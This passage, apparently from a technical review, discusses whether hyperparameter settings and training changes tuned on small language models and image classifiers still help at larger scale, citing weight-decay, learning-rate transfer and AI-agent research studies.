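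A small sweep judged by pretraining loss alone could choose the wrong weight decay if developers later fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), even if the sweep uses exactly the data that the large model will use. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models after fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better, but some with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups of models a lower loss sometimes went with worse results. The weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best one for the fine-tuned model.

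### Settings that researchers retested at larger sizes

The best evidence that small-model tuning carries over comes from training the larger model and comparing it with a tuned baseline. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for each part of a 50-million-parameter model, then used them to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times as much compute. The larger model reached the same loss 27% faster than it did with the best settings shared across all parts.

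*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports a retest of learning-rate transfer over a wider range. The researchers tuned one base learning rate at 208 million parameters and used it for runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. At the largest budget, a strong baseline with the ordinary Muon optimizer would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and this advantage grew steadily with scale. Because the optimizer changed along with the scaling rules, we can't tell how much of the gain came from transferring the learning rate well.

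AI agents now do this kind of search too. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents looked for ways to make a small language model more efficient, using training runs of at most ten minutes on one GPU. A further search combined their discoveries into a new training program, which the researchers then ran for an hour. At equal compute, its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the reference program. At about the same model size, its loss on held-out text was 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295. This shows that the combined discoveries still helped when training ran six times as long, but not that they would help in a larger model.

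The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose testbed Chen and colleagues adapted, retested changes found on a small language model on a larger one. According to Fortune (2026), he let an agent run 700 experiments on the small model over two days, and it found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, these changes sped up training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. Some of them may have stopped helping at the larger size despite the overall speedup, so testing them in groups would show which ones to keep.

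Findings from a small experiment can reverse in a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an agent that first tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters, then moved to one with 22 million and a dataset with 100 classes instead of 10. Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images, lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the larger one's by 0.77. The dataset changed along with the model, so size may not have been the cause. The agent kept its old settings and retested them only after a person told it to. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held, and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.
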